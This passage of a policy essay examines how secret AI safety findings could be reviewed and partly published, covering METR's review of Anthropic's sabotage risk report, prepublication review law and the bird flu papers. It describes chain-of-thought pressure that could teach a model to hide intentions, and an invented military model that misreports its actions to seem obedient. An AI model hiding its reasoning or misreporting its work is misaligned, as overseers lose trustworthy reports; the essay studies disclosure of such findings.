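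METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the figures, but recommended that it summarise them. Anthropic then said in the public version that it had shared a compute estimate with METR, and added some details about the differences between the two models. Readers therefore know which part of the argument they have to take on trust. METR also had to trust Anthropic to some extent, because it could not directly verify the compute estimates.

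The review also uncovered a mistake. Anthropic had first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Training of that kind could teach a model to hide bad intentions from people who read its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An outsider with only the public text could hardly have found the mistake.

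METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought Anthropic was too confident that its tests would reveal hidden misaligned reasoning. It published this disagreement in its review, along with three significant and nine minor issues that remained after the revisions, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft. The public could therefore read a dissent from a reviewer that had seen the redacted evidence, which readers of the Iraq white paper could not.

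Anthropic and METR repeated the exercise in 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed an unredacted report that Anthropic had shared on 3 March about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR had already reviewed the 11 February version, so it published both reviews, with an appendix on how they differed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), on the risks of AI systems automating research, drew on a text that included five passages missing from the public one, and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

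These later reviews raised a practical problem, because an attestation applies to a particular text and authors keep revising. In May METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report so that it matched the updated review in content, "though not necessarily in exact wording". METR promised another review if any changes affected its opinion. Until the update came out, readers had to check which version METR was referring to.

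### An attester chosen by the author

One objection to METR's attestation is that Anthropic chose METR, decided what it could see, and had the right under a nondisclosure agreement to review its text before publication. A reviewer that wants access to the next model also has a reason to soften its criticism of this one. METR's checks on Anthropic's answers were limited too. Anthropic asked for volunteers to be interviewed and let METR contact other employees privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. METR found no substantial inconsistencies. It published the list of assumptions it had asked Anthropic to confirm but could not publish the answers, so readers do not know which ones the company confirmed.

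METR's reply rests partly on its record, which includes disclosing all of these limits itself. According to METR, Anthropic made no changes in its publication review, which both sides understood as a check for leaks, not a chance to approve the conclusions. METR's questions led to corrections in the report, and its remaining disagreements are public.

A more general reply is that whoever holds a secret controls access to it, so no attester can be completely independent of the author. The Senate Intelligence Committee was far more independent of the CIA than METR is of Anthropic. But its comparison came out 21 months after the white paper, and the CIA still got to review it. METR published its findings on the same day as the report, when readers could use them.

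The objection has much more force against METR's judgement of whether the overall risk is low than against its answers to narrow factual questions. Those questions are whether each cut is marked and whether the hidden passages fit the company's reasons for hiding them. A false answer to either would badly damage METR's reputation if the full text ever leaked, but a friendly reviewer could lean towards the company in judging the overall risk without stating anything false. Letting someone other than the author pick the attester would help most with that judgement. One good choice would be a person who had dissented from the secret report. In 2002, for example, the Air Force's intelligence director could have seen within minutes that the white paper omitted his footnote.

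## Prepublication review of what cleared researchers write

A member of a cleared body who thinks its public summary is misleading normally has to submit any article saying so to an agency for review before publishing it. This prepublication review can apply to a person's writing for the rest of their life, whereas a sponsor's security review covers one report from one institution.

### What a clearance holder agrees to

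The duty to submit writing for review comes from contracts. Everyone who gets access to classified information signs Standard Form 312, which requires them to check with an authorised official before disclosing information if they are unsure whether it is classified. People who need *sensitive compartmented information* (SCI), which mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods, also sign Form 4414. In it, they agree to submit for review any writing that contains SCI, that describes activities related to it, or that they "have reason to believe" derives from it.

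In Just Security's *The New Intelligence Community Directive on Prepublication Review*, Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, and John Fitzpatrick, a former National Security Council official, compared these forms with agencies' own policies, which often required much more. The State Department, for example, required current staff to submit everything they wanted to publish that related to American foreign policy. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, required its own staff to submit everything intended for public release, classified or not, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Requires Pre-Publication Review of All Public Information*.

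In July 2024 the Director of National Intelligence issued Directive 711, the first set of prepublication review rules for all the intelligence agencies. A later memo, ODNI's *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711*, accompanies it. The directive lists material that may need review, including scholarly papers, speeches, presentations, graphics, websites, social media posts, book reviews, résumés and novels. The list is open-ended and doesn't mention code, so a researcher who releases the software behind an experiment should probably treat it like the paper.

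Authors must submit the material before they show it to anyone without the right clearance, including co-authors, peer reviewers, editors and their own lawyers. This is awkward for scientists, who usually write in groups and circulate drafts early.

Current intelligence staff submit to their own agency, and former staff to the last intelligence agency that employed them. Outsiders, such as people from industry, submit to the agency that sponsored their clearance. If the text touches on another agency's secrets, the first agency refers it there and then sends the author a single combined answer. ODNI gave the agencies these targets:

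| Step | Papers and articles | Books and other long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Refer the text to another agency | 10 business days | 15 days |
| Other agency replies | 15 business days | 45 days |
| Author gets a full answer | 30 business days | 90 days |

An author then has 60 business days to appeal a refusal in writing, and the agency aims to decide within another 30. A different official must handle the appeal. After that, the author can sue.

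Someone who skips prepublication review can lose their clearance and the proceeds of a book, and may face prosecution, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, an advocacy group.

### What the courts have allowed

Victor Marchetti left the CIA in 1969 and later planned an article and a book about it. The agency asked a court to enforce the secrecy agreement he had signed. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court ruled that courts could enforce the agreement, because the government needs secrecy for defence and foreign relations and may therefore ask employees to promise it.

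The court let the CIA stop Marchetti from publishing classified information that the government had not already released, but held that the First Amendment protected his right to publish the rest, whatever the agreement said. He could challenge a refusal in court, although the judges would not consider whether the information deserved to be classified. The court thought the CIA should respond to a submission within 30 days. The CIA first asked for 339 cuts to the book, which came out in 1974 with 168 blank spaces.

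Frank Snepp, another former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim in court that the book contained any secrets. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court nonetheless ruled 6–3, without hearing oral argument, that he had to hand over all his profits.

The majority reasoned that Snepp had broken a duty of trust by deciding for himself what was safe to publish. A former officer might think a detail harmless when the agency, with its broader knowledge, could see the danger. Foreign intelligence services and secret sources might also stop cooperating if they thought the CIA could not control what its officers published. In a footnote, the majority added that the agency could impose reasonable restrictions even without a signed agreement. The three dissenters objected that neither a statute nor the contract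 provided for taking the profits of a book that revealed nothing secret.

Most academic researchers earn nothing from their papers, so Snepp's penalty would hardly trouble them. They would worry more about losing a clearance or having a court block a publication.

Five former officials challenged the whole system in 2019, arguing that the CIA, the Defense Department, the NSA and ODNI required authors to submit too much, gave reviewers vague standards and set no binding deadlines. In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), the same appeals court that had decided Marchetti's case ruled against them. It treated *Snepp* as controlling and asked only whether the agencies' rules were a reasonable way to protect secrets from people who had agreed to keep them. The court found the rules reasonable and the standards clear enough. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

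An author with a security clearance can publish anything unclassified, but may first have to wait for an agency to confirm that it is unclassified.

### How long reviews take

When the CIA began prepublication review in the 1950s, it reviewed the writing of only a few officials. By 2015 it was reviewing 184,000 pages a year, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. Reviewers have to check those pages against a large and growing number of classification decisions.

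Goitein and Fitzpatrick report that reviewing a book can take years, even at agencies that aim for 30 days. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst and one of the plaintiffs in *Edgar*, said the agency took 11 months to review one of his books. The State Department returned former Secretary of State Hillary Clinton's book in two months. Its review board had warned reviewers that they might "get a high-level Department official call" if they were late. These are individual cases, mostly chosen by critics, and they involve memoirs and policy books, so they don't show how long an agency would take to review a ten-page technical paper.

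Some authors also dispute what reviewers removed. The CIA made Ali Soufan, a former FBI agent, cut material from his book even though the material had already appeared in congressional hearings and earlier books. Mark Fallon, a former Navy investigator and a plaintiff in *Edgar*, said some cuts to his book seemed intended only to spare the government embarrassment.

The best-documented case of interference involves John Bolton, who wrote a critical memoir after serving as President Trump's national security adviser. According to Just Security, a career official and a colleague spent hundreds of hours on his manuscript until the official was satisfied that it contained nothing classified. White House officials told her not to issue a final decision. A political appointee who had never done such work then began a second review. The officials could delay the book by continuing to review it,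 without identifying a secret in it.

### Directive 711 and its critics

ODNI wrote Directive 711 partly because the congressional intelligence committees had asked in 2017 for a common policy. Its central rule requires authors to submit a text if "a fully-informed person" with access to covered intelligence could reasonably think that the text includes or draws on such intelligence. *Covered intelligence* means classified intelligence and related classified information.

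The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway, both former national security officials, criticized this rule in Just Security's *The ODNI’s New and Disappointing Prepublication Review Process*. They argued that an author knows only part of what is secret, and so cannot know what a fully informed person would think of a sentence that looks harmless. To be safe, the author would have to submit almost everything with any connection to government work. They expected agencies to receive a flood of harmless manuscripts while other authors stopped following the rules.

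Goitein and Fitzpatrick thought this was a misreading of the rule. They took "fully-informed" to mean familiar with the intelligence the author had been allowed to see. On that reading, the rule was close to one Goldsmith and Hathaway had themselves proposed, and much narrower than the agencies' existing policies.

ODNI issued its memo after receiving questions about the phrase, some from people who feared they now had to submit everything. It explained that authors need not submit a text if they have a factual basis for believing that a reasonable, informed intelligence professional would not consider it classified. They should submit a text they think is unclassified if they believe such a professional might reasonably disagree. This is closer to Goitein and Fitzpatrick's reading, but Goldsmith and Hathaway still have a point, because the author has to guess the opinion of someone who may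 know more.

Both pairs of authors agreed about most of the rest. They welcomed the appeals process, since at least half of the agencies' earlier policies had none. The directive also requires agencies to publish their rules and contact details, restrict who sees a manuscript, and keep searchable records of each request. An agency may no longer punish an author for publishing what it has approved, but the Justice Department could still prosecute.

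Both pairs complained about the lack of a binding deadline. The agencies need only "strive" to meet their targets, and if a review takes more than 30 business days, they have to send the author an update every four weeks, so an agency could delay a review for years and still comply. Goitein and Fitzpatrick pointed to a proposal from the Knight First Amendment Institute that would allow 14 days for a text of 1,500 to 10,000 words, a range that includes many scientific papers. Some experts would treat a missed deadline as approval, while others would only bar the agency from taking administrative action against the author.

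Reviewers may also ask authors to remove unclassified information that a law or regulation protects. Goitein and Fitzpatrick worried that agencies would withhold approval until the author complied. This could easily happen to an alignment paper describing a weakness in a model that a company had shared in confidence.

The directive has a large gap because ODNI has authority only over the intelligence agencies. Goldsmith and Hathaway read it as not covering people whose clearances came from elsewhere, such as much of the Defense Department. An adviser cleared through a Pentagon research office could face different rules from a colleague cleared by an intelligence agency.

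ODNI gave the agencies 180 days to adopt matching policies and still listed the directive as current in July 2026. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether reviews have become faster. Agencies report their figures to ODNI each year, and ODNI must audit each agency at least once every five years, so the first audits might not come until 2029.

### The government's case

The strongest reason for review is that nobody can take back a published secret. Prosecuting the author may deter others, but it won't protect a source whom a foreign government has already identified. Authors are also badly placed to judge the risk alone, as the Supreme Court said in *Snepp*. A researcher may not know that a figure in their paper matches one in a classified report they never read.

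A second argument is that foreign governments can't be sure a newspaper report about a secret programme is right, but they can be surer if someone who worked on the programme repeats it. So reviewers may object to information that anyone can find online. Even Goldsmith and Hathaway disagree with each other about whether this argument justifies silencing former officials.

The government can also point out that nobody has to accept a clearance, and that review can help authors. Approval gives an author some protection if the text reveals a secret, whereas someone who publishes without asking remains personally responsible. In the directive, ODNI told reviewers to be impartial and free of political bias, and to leave room to help authors find unclassified wording.

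There is also a reasonable case against an automatic deadline, after which silence would count as consent. A manuscript may draw on the secrets of several agencies, and if one office lacked the staff to review it in time, publication could expose an informant.

These arguments support checking some texts before publication, but they do much less to justify a lifelong duty to submit work for review. Goldsmith and Hathaway would require review only from people who have held a top-secret clearance with access to SCI in the past ten years, with a few exceptions for especially sensitive programmes. Publishing a secret would still be a crime for everyone else. The arguments also don't justify reviewing short papers without a firm deadline, since the agencies could set one for them and allow more time for books.

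### The draft agreement of May 2026

In May 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets employment rules for the civil service, proposed a nondisclosure agreement for federal employees. OPM's *Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2026) defined protected material as all "non-public, confidential, or proprietary information", including internal operations and any "sensitive, pre-decisional or deliberative material" that the law says employees should not disclose. A government laboratory's draft report on an AI model could fall under that definition even if it contained nothing classified.

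OPM justified the plan by citing leaks about immigration raids, a military operation in Venezuela and draft personnel rules. It said that the form only records duties employees already have, and that it preserves their right to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. Agencies could choose whether to use the form.

*Signing paperwork won't stop government leaks* (2026), a Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times, questioned the point of the form if it changed nothing and raised the concern that officials would use its vague wording to intimidate staff. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, objected that restricting employees' speech also keeps the public from hearing what they would have said.

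Accounts differ on how long the nondisclosure duty would last. FedManager's *House Democrats Move to Block Federal Worker NDA Restrictions* gives the term as the period of employment plus five years, while the Office of Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi's *Krishnamoorthi, Landsman Lead 44-Member Effort Opposing Trump Administration Proposal Requiring Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026) calls the agreements "indefinite". Daniels (2026) reports in *Trump administration proposes governmentwide NDAs* that former employees would need written permission from an authorised official to speak about confidential information. That would come close to prepublication review for people who never held a clearance.

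Employees might not feel free to refuse to sign the new form. Since 30 July, agencies have been able to count an employee's refusal to comply with nondisclosure obligations against them when judging their suitability for federal service. International Business Times UK's *Trump's New Rule Expands Grounds To Fire Federal Workers* reports that OPM has the final say and can order a removal. OPM had asked the public what should happen to staff who would not sign, so it may not have decided whether a refusal would count.

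OPM received more than 30,000 comments on its draft governmentwide NDA (Wagner, 2026, *Lawmakers, unions and civil society groups urge withdrawal of governmentwide NDA plan*). In August, a watchdog found that the NSA's existing nondisclosure agreements did not comply with whistleblower law (Wagner, 2026, *Watchdog*). The NSA's agreements are separate from OPM's draft, but the finding gave critics a reason to doubt OPM's assurances about whistleblowers.

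The plan was still unfinished in mid-November, when two House Democrats introduced a bill to bar federal spending on finalising or implementing it, according to Wagner (2026), in *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge*. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January.

The draft is for civilian employees. A JASON member who works through a contractor would probably not have to sign it, but an expert whom an agency hires as a temporary employee might.

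### One summer as an adviser

Suppose a university researcher spends a summer advising a cleared body on AI. An intelligence agency sponsors her clearance, and she signs both forms. She reads a secret report on a model that behaved well whenever it detected a test. That autumn, she and two colleagues without clearances start a paper on how often publicly available models can tell a test from ordinary use. Many researchers are already working openly on this question.

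She first has to decide whether to submit the paper. If she planned the experiments before the summer and they use only public models, she has factual grounds to think that an informed professional would not consider the paper classified. A dated research plan would help her show this. But suppose she thinks of another experiment in September and can't tell whether she would have thought of it without the secret report. An official might reasonably say that the experiment derives from the report, so she should submit the paper.

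She should do this before her colleagues see the new section, because they are not cleared to read it. They can carry on with the original experiments in the meantime. If one of them independently suggests the same extra experiment, she can't safely tell him why she hesitates.

The reviewing agency aims to answer within 30 business days, or about six weeks. A researcher whose conference deadline is eight weeks away would then have two weeks left to make changes. If the agency refuses part of the paper and she spends two weeks writing an appeal, the appeal would take another six weeks even if it ran on time, and she would miss the deadline. If she does submit the paper, conference reviewers may ask for new results within days, and her reply could need clearance as well. After a talk, she would have to judge for herself which questions she could answer.

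The agency might clear everything except the extra experiment. Her colleagues would then lose that result, and she may not be able to explain why. A group that has never seen the secret report could run the same experiment and publish it the next day. The cut would still protect something if her name on the result would have confirmed what the government knew. Otherwise, the government would gain very little from it.

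Most of her papers would probably need no review, and a review that met its targets would be tolerable. The uncertainty would be harder to accept, because she would face the same questions about every later paper on this subject. Goitein and Fitzpatrick write that many people, including one of the two, have turned down national security posts because of the lifetime duty to submit their writing for review. A cleared body on AI could therefore fail to recruit the active researchers it most needs, or recruit them only after they have stopped publishing.

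### The voluntary review of cryptography papers

In the late 1970s, university researchers without clearances were inventing strong codes and publishing them, and the NSA could not use prepublication review to stop them. An NSA employee wrote to a professional society in 1977 to warn that publishing such work might break export laws. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, but lifted it after protests.

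The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then asked for talks. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a study group, which recommended a voluntary scheme in February 1981. Authors would send the NSA their papers on cryptography, and the agency could ask for changes and explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, with most members chosen from nominations by the president of the National Academy of Sciences. The author could still publish regardless of the committee's view.

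Inman had raised the possibility of legal controls, and researchers who accepted the voluntary scheme much preferred it to a law with criminal penalties. The scheme also caused little delay, because a journal could consider a paper while the NSA read it. Some researchers agreed that a paper could conceivably do harm and were willing to listen.

Davida, a member of the study group, dissented. He thought that restraints would weaken research that banks and other businesses needed to protect their data, and that the NSA had not shown that open publication was doing damage. The agency could hardly have proved this to him without revealing secrets. Researchers who shared his view could ignore the scheme because they had not signed any agreement.

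The NSA therefore depended on persuasion, which could fail even when an author's employer cooperated. In 1989 Xerox showed the agency a paper on fast encryption by its scientist Ralph Merkle, and withheld it from publication when the NSA objected. Someone passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

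## Which parts of an AI alignment finding need secrecy

Under the voluntary cryptography scheme, the NSA could ask an author to change part of a paper without blocking publication of the rest. Officials could treat an alignment finding the same way, because an attacker could use some parts of it far more easily than others.

### Six parts of a finding

An official reviewing a finding can decide separately whether to keep secret its conclusion, its confidence level, the class of system it covers, the test method, the raw evidence, and the identity and use of the system.

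In an invented example, a cleared body tests a language model that a military headquarters uses to plan supply movements. The model gives instructions to other software and then reports what it has done. In 18 of 200 exercises, the report left out or misdescribed one of the model's actions. Nearly all the errors made the model look more obedient than it had been, so the body's members doubt that the errors were ordinary mistakes.

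| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The model misreported its own actions in 9 percent of tests, mostly not by ordinary mistake |
| Confidence | High for the tests, moderate for real use; one member dissents |
| Class of system | Language models trained to carry out long tasks with little supervision |
| Test method | Comparing the model's reports with an independent record of its actions |
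| Raw evidence | The 200 exercises, the model's outputs and the independent records |
| Identity and use | The model's name, its developer, the headquarters and the plans it helps to make |

Publishing the conclusion would help the most people. Developers of similar models could look for the same fault, officers elsewhere could check reports they had accepted without question, and members of Congress could ask what the department was doing about it. Publication could hurt the units that rely on the model, but only if an enemy could tell which model it was. It would also embarrass the department, but that is not a lawful reason for secrecy. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on how outside evaluators working with AI companies could publish their results, cites a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that makes a similar distinction. It would let a developer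 remove security-sensitive or commercially sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

The 9 percent figure means little without a statement of how confident the finding is. With 200 exercises, a standard 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about 6 to 14 percent. That range accounts only for chance, and the dissenting member thinks the exercises were too unlike real work for the figure to apply there. Publishing these doubts would harm hardly anyone. Tenet's worry about revealing gaps in American intelligence to an enemy applies only weakly, because the doubts concern a laboratory test. A statement that the tests could not detect a particular kind of misreporting would be an exception, because an attacker might find it useful.

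Other developers need to know the class of system to tell whether the finding concerns them. "AI systems" would be too broad to help, and "military planning models" could identify a single product if the armed forces had only one. The body could instead describe how the developer trained the model and what sort of task it performed. But leaving out the word "military" would hide from voters that a model with this fault was helping to plan military operations, and they have a reasonable interest in knowing that.

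Deciding whether to keep the test method secret is harder. The one-line description in the table would let other laboratories build their own version of the test. A complete description would also help a dishonest developer train a model to pass it, and would show an attacker what the testers had not checked. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) discusses the related question of how much a company should tell outside evaluators about its safeguards. The options range from a general list of safeguards to a description that includes the exact thresholds at which filters act. If a company may reasonably keep thresholds from evaluators it has agreed to work with, a cleared body can reasonably keep similar details from the public.

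Most of the raw evidence should stay secret, because the exercises might contain real routes and stock levels, and the outputs could show an attacker how to reproduce the failure. Researchers would want to read this evidence to judge whether the members were right to rule out ordinary mistakes. The body could partly meet that need by repeating the tests on a commercial model with made-up civilian tasks, then publishing that data after checking that it wouldn't show an attacker how to cause the failure.

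The system's identity and use are the details that would help an enemy most and other developers least. People who need these details, such as the company that built the model and the officers who rely on it, can receive them in secret. Withholding them achieves less if the department has already announced the contract, and much less once the model is out of service.

### The argument for release

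The case for publishing the conclusion, even when the rest stays secret, rests on three premises:

- Misalignment may arise from training methods that civilian and foreign developers also use.
- Those developers can fix only the faults they know about.
- The conclusion alone gives an adversary little.

If all three hold, keeping the conclusion secret leaves a fault in many other models and protects almost nothing.

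Some evidence suggests that military and civilian developers share training methods. JASON's *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024) gives AI and large language models as examples of technology that companies develop and national defence increasingly depends on. A military model built on a commercial one would carry over much of its training. But the department could have caused the misreporting itself when it adapted the model, so the commercial model may not have the same fault. The body could investigate by testing the commercial model. If that model never misreported its actions, the case for warning other developers would be much weaker.

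If a rival's military software has the same fault, publishing the finding would also alert the rival. Some officials would rather leave the rival with unreliable planning software. That may be sensible if the worst result is a misrouted convoy, but it would be reckless if the rival used similar models to warn of an attack, since a false warning could start a war that neither side wanted. Officials will rarely know enough about a rival's systems to be sure which case they face.

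Developers can fix only the faults they know about, but researchers may discover a fault without the government's help. In that case, an official finding mainly adds evidence from a realistic setting. A developer who first learns of the fault from a finding that gives only the conclusion knows to look for it, but not where to start. This is an argument for releasing an outline of the method as well.

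Outsiders also need the outline to check the claim. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample was tiny and Navaie coded it alone, but the 95 percent interval for the share of papers citing such a check still reached only 27.8 percent. If researchers seldom check open papers, they are even less likely to check a government statement that gives them no way to repeat the test.

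The most serious objections are to the claim that the conclusion gives an adversary little. One is that a known weakness in a deployed weapon invites attack. An enemy who knew that a supply planner sometimes misreported its actions might send false messages, hoping commanders would blame the model, or strike while they were checking its work. The danger is greatest if the enemy can identify the system and the department can't repair it quickly. Withholding the system's identity removes much of this danger, and the body could also delay releasing the conclusion until the department had repaired or withdrawn the model. The delay would need an end date, or a department could keep the fault secret indefinitely by never fixing it.

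Officials may also object, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did over spent fuel, that an adversary could combine individually harmless details to uncover a secret. The class of system, the date of the report, a contract notice and a member's published research interests might together identify the model. A body could test this objection by asking an analyst who had not read the secret report to identify the model from the draft and public sources. If the analyst succeeded, the body would know which details to make vaguer. The test could not cover information that an adversary had stolen, so the analyst's failure would be reassuring but not conclusive.

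A published failure may also reveal a capability. The invented model had to be able to carry out a long task before it could misreport its actions, so a rival who read the conclusion would learn that the American military had such a model. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a proposal for cooperation between government AI safety institutes, puts early safety results in a "gray area" partly because they could leak research on capabilities. That concern is about sharing between friendly governments, so it is stronger for publication.

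*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) has similar advice for a team that believes it has built a conscious system. The team should share what it learns but generally should not publish the full technical details, because others could copy the system and mistreat it. Vetted experts and authorities could still see them.

The strength of the capability objection depends on what companies already sell. Commercial models can already carry out long tasks, so the conclusion in the invented example would reveal little that a rival did not know. If the failure required an ability that no public model had, the body might have to describe the failure in more general terms or wait until public models caught up.

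### The bird flu papers

Biologists have already tried to publish a conclusion and withhold the details. H5N1, a strain of bird flu, had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded research by two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin. Both produced altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. In 2011 Fouchier sent a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent one to *Nature*.

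The government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts. Its members agreed unanimously that the journals should greatly limit the experimental details. NIH announced this on 20 December in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The board wanted the public to learn the general conclusion, that the virus could adapt to spread among mammals more easily than scientists had believed, but not how to repeat the experiments. The government promised to set up a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them.

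Epstein (2025) writes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power over the papers. Even so, both journals held them back during the discussion, and influenza researchers paused this type of experiment.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted papers under tight security. They concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers. Their report, which appears in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), gives several practical reasons:

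- Laboratories scattered around the world wanted the details so that they could watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. No organisation had agreed to decide who qualified, and nobody knew how so many recipients would keep the details confidential.
- The experiments used familiar methods, so knowledgeable scientists could work out what the editors had removed.
- Setting up a lawful system across many countries would take time, and the public health need was urgent.

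Secrecy also posed an international problem. Under a 2011 agreement, countries that supply influenza viruses expect a share of the benefits from research on them. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* warned that some of those countries might see restrictions on the results as a breach and become less willing to send samples. With fewer samples, the virus that people feared could have been harder to detect.

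When the NSABB met again at the end of March, it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further changes (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). The majority no longer thought the papers would enable anyone to cause harm soon, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. It also expected the details to help health officials, and feared that withholding them would damage international cooperation. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper could still directly enable misuse, and that existing surveillance was too weak to make much use of the details soon.

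Collins accepted the board's advice on 19 April in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Board members weighed the reasons for the reversal differently. The official findings mainly emphasised the lower danger and the benefits to public health. But one member, Ken Berns, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that officials had "found out they couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international system for passing on the details and no agency wanted to run one. Both reasons probably mattered. The case shows that restricted sharing can fail when there is no organisation to manage it, but it doesn't show whether the redactions would have prevented misuse of the research.

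The bird flu case also partly supports releasing an alignment conclusion. NIH had announced the conclusion about bird flu more than four months before either paper came out, and the difficult argument was over details that other scientists wanted to use. A cleared body that announced that a model misreported its actions could likewise expect developers to ask for the tests, and it would need an answer ready.

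It might not be able to give that answer in a leading journal. According to the Congressional Research Service, *Nature*'s editors decided after the dispute that they would no longer consider redacting key details or limiting access to selected readers. To publish there, a body would have to write a paper that was complete without the secret evidence, perhaps using the tests on a commercial model.

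### Sharing AI details with a few people

Navaie proposes a "disclosure ladder" for alignment research with four levels: full publication, publication with redactions, controlled access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. In the invented example, the body could publish the conclusion, confidence and class of system in full, and the test method with redactions. It could give vetted researchers access to the raw evidence and release the model's identity after the model left service.

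The ladder depends on separating evidence that a claim is true from information that would help someone build or misuse a system. Navaie compares this to how drug companies publish trial protocols and side-effect data without publishing how they make the drug. The comparison works well for a test that shows only how often a model fails, but less well when the best evidence is a transcript that also shows how to make the model fail.

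Nobody managed to set up controlled access to the bird flu research. It should be easier for an American alignment finding, because fewer organisations train the most advanced models than monitor influenza, and some AI developers' staff already have clearances. But the recipients would be commercial rivals who might use the details to improve their own products, and the government would be unlikely to give foreign developers access. Those developers could learn of the fault only from the public text, so the conclusion would still need to be published.

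Navaie would also make it harder to withhold information without a good reason. A review committee would have to write down who might misuse the information and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, which level of the ladder applied, and when to reconsider. If any of these were missing, the committee should not approve the restriction. An official could easily answer these questions for the model's name, but would struggle to explain how anyone could misuse the 9 percent figure without knowing the name. The scheme is one researcher's proposal and has no legal force, but an agency could use the same questions when reviewing a finding.

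### Fundamental research and JASON's advice

American policy has long favoured openness for research that scientists would normally publish. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson examined officials' fears that the Soviet Union was exploiting American science. It found that open scientific communication posed no material danger in the near term compared with other ways of acquiring technology. The panel thought most university research should be completely open and some should clearly be classified, but that lighter restrictions might suit a small "gray area" in between.

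President Reagan adopted a simpler rule. Under the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), also known as NSDD-189, the products of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". *Fundamental research* means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, unlike product development and other work that they ordinarily keep private for commercial or security reasons. If national security requires control over fundamental research at a university or laboratory, the agency should classify it. Agencies must consider classification before they award a grant, so that researchers know the terms when they begin, and must also review grants periodically.

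The directive allows other restrictions if a statute provides for them. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported that academics were relieved by the directive but warned that it contained a loophole. Export controls are one such restriction. According to the Congressional Research Service, federally funded work loses its fundamental research exemption from these controls if the government requires prepublication review for security reasons. If the work involves a controlled technology, a researcher may then need a licence to share information with a foreign colleague, even one in the same American laboratory. An agency that added such a review to an AI grant as a mild precaution could therefore restrict the research much more than it intended.

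A cleared body that works from secret evidence cannot rely on the directive to publish its report, because researchers do not ordinarily publish such work. The directive is more useful to a university team that uses an ordinary federal grant to repeat the body's test on a commercial model. If this work counts as fundamental research, the agency should either classify it or, unless a statute provides otherwise, leave it unrestricted. The public could learn from unrestricted results whether the fault was widespread, even if the government never released the original finding.

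After its 2019 request to JASON, the National Science Foundation, which funds much of this kind of university research, asked the group how to identify and protect sensitive research. In the 2024 report, JASON judged that the principles behind the 1985 directive "remain valid", although China's rise and the shorter path from academic research to products called for new precautions. It advised the foundation to judge projects one at a time instead of restricting whole fields, because risks can vary widely within a field. JASON also warned that formal controls raise costs, slow the development of new technology and discourage some people from taking part.

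After the bird flu dispute, NIH reviewed 785 projects involving certain dangerous pathogens and toxins under a new government policy. It identified only ten as research that others could directly misuse to cause serious harm, according to the Congressional Research Service. Restricting all 785 would have burdened many researchers and provided very little protection. An agency that made "AI deception" a secret subject would probably make that mistake, because the term covers harmless experiments on public models as well as faults in military ones.

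JASON called a project sensitive if releasing information about it "could have a significant, direct, and predictable impact on national security". It also advised the foundation to consider how close the research was to practical use. The invented planning model is already in use, so its identity and the details of its failures would easily qualify as sensitive. The conclusion probably would not, since an enemy would have to identify the model and then find a way to exploit the fault. But JASON wrote this standard for grants, and it does not bind an official who classifies a cleared body's report. The classification order does not require the damage that official expects to be direct.

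## What governments and AI companies now publish from AI testing

An official who classifies a whole finding doesn't have to separate the parts that could be published from those that must stay secret, but the public then sees none of it. President Trump did roughly this in June 2026, when he ordered agencies to build a secret test of AI models' hacking abilities and made no provision for publishing the results. Other testers, including Congress's auditors, the British government and AI companies, have published much more this year.

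### Executive Order 14409

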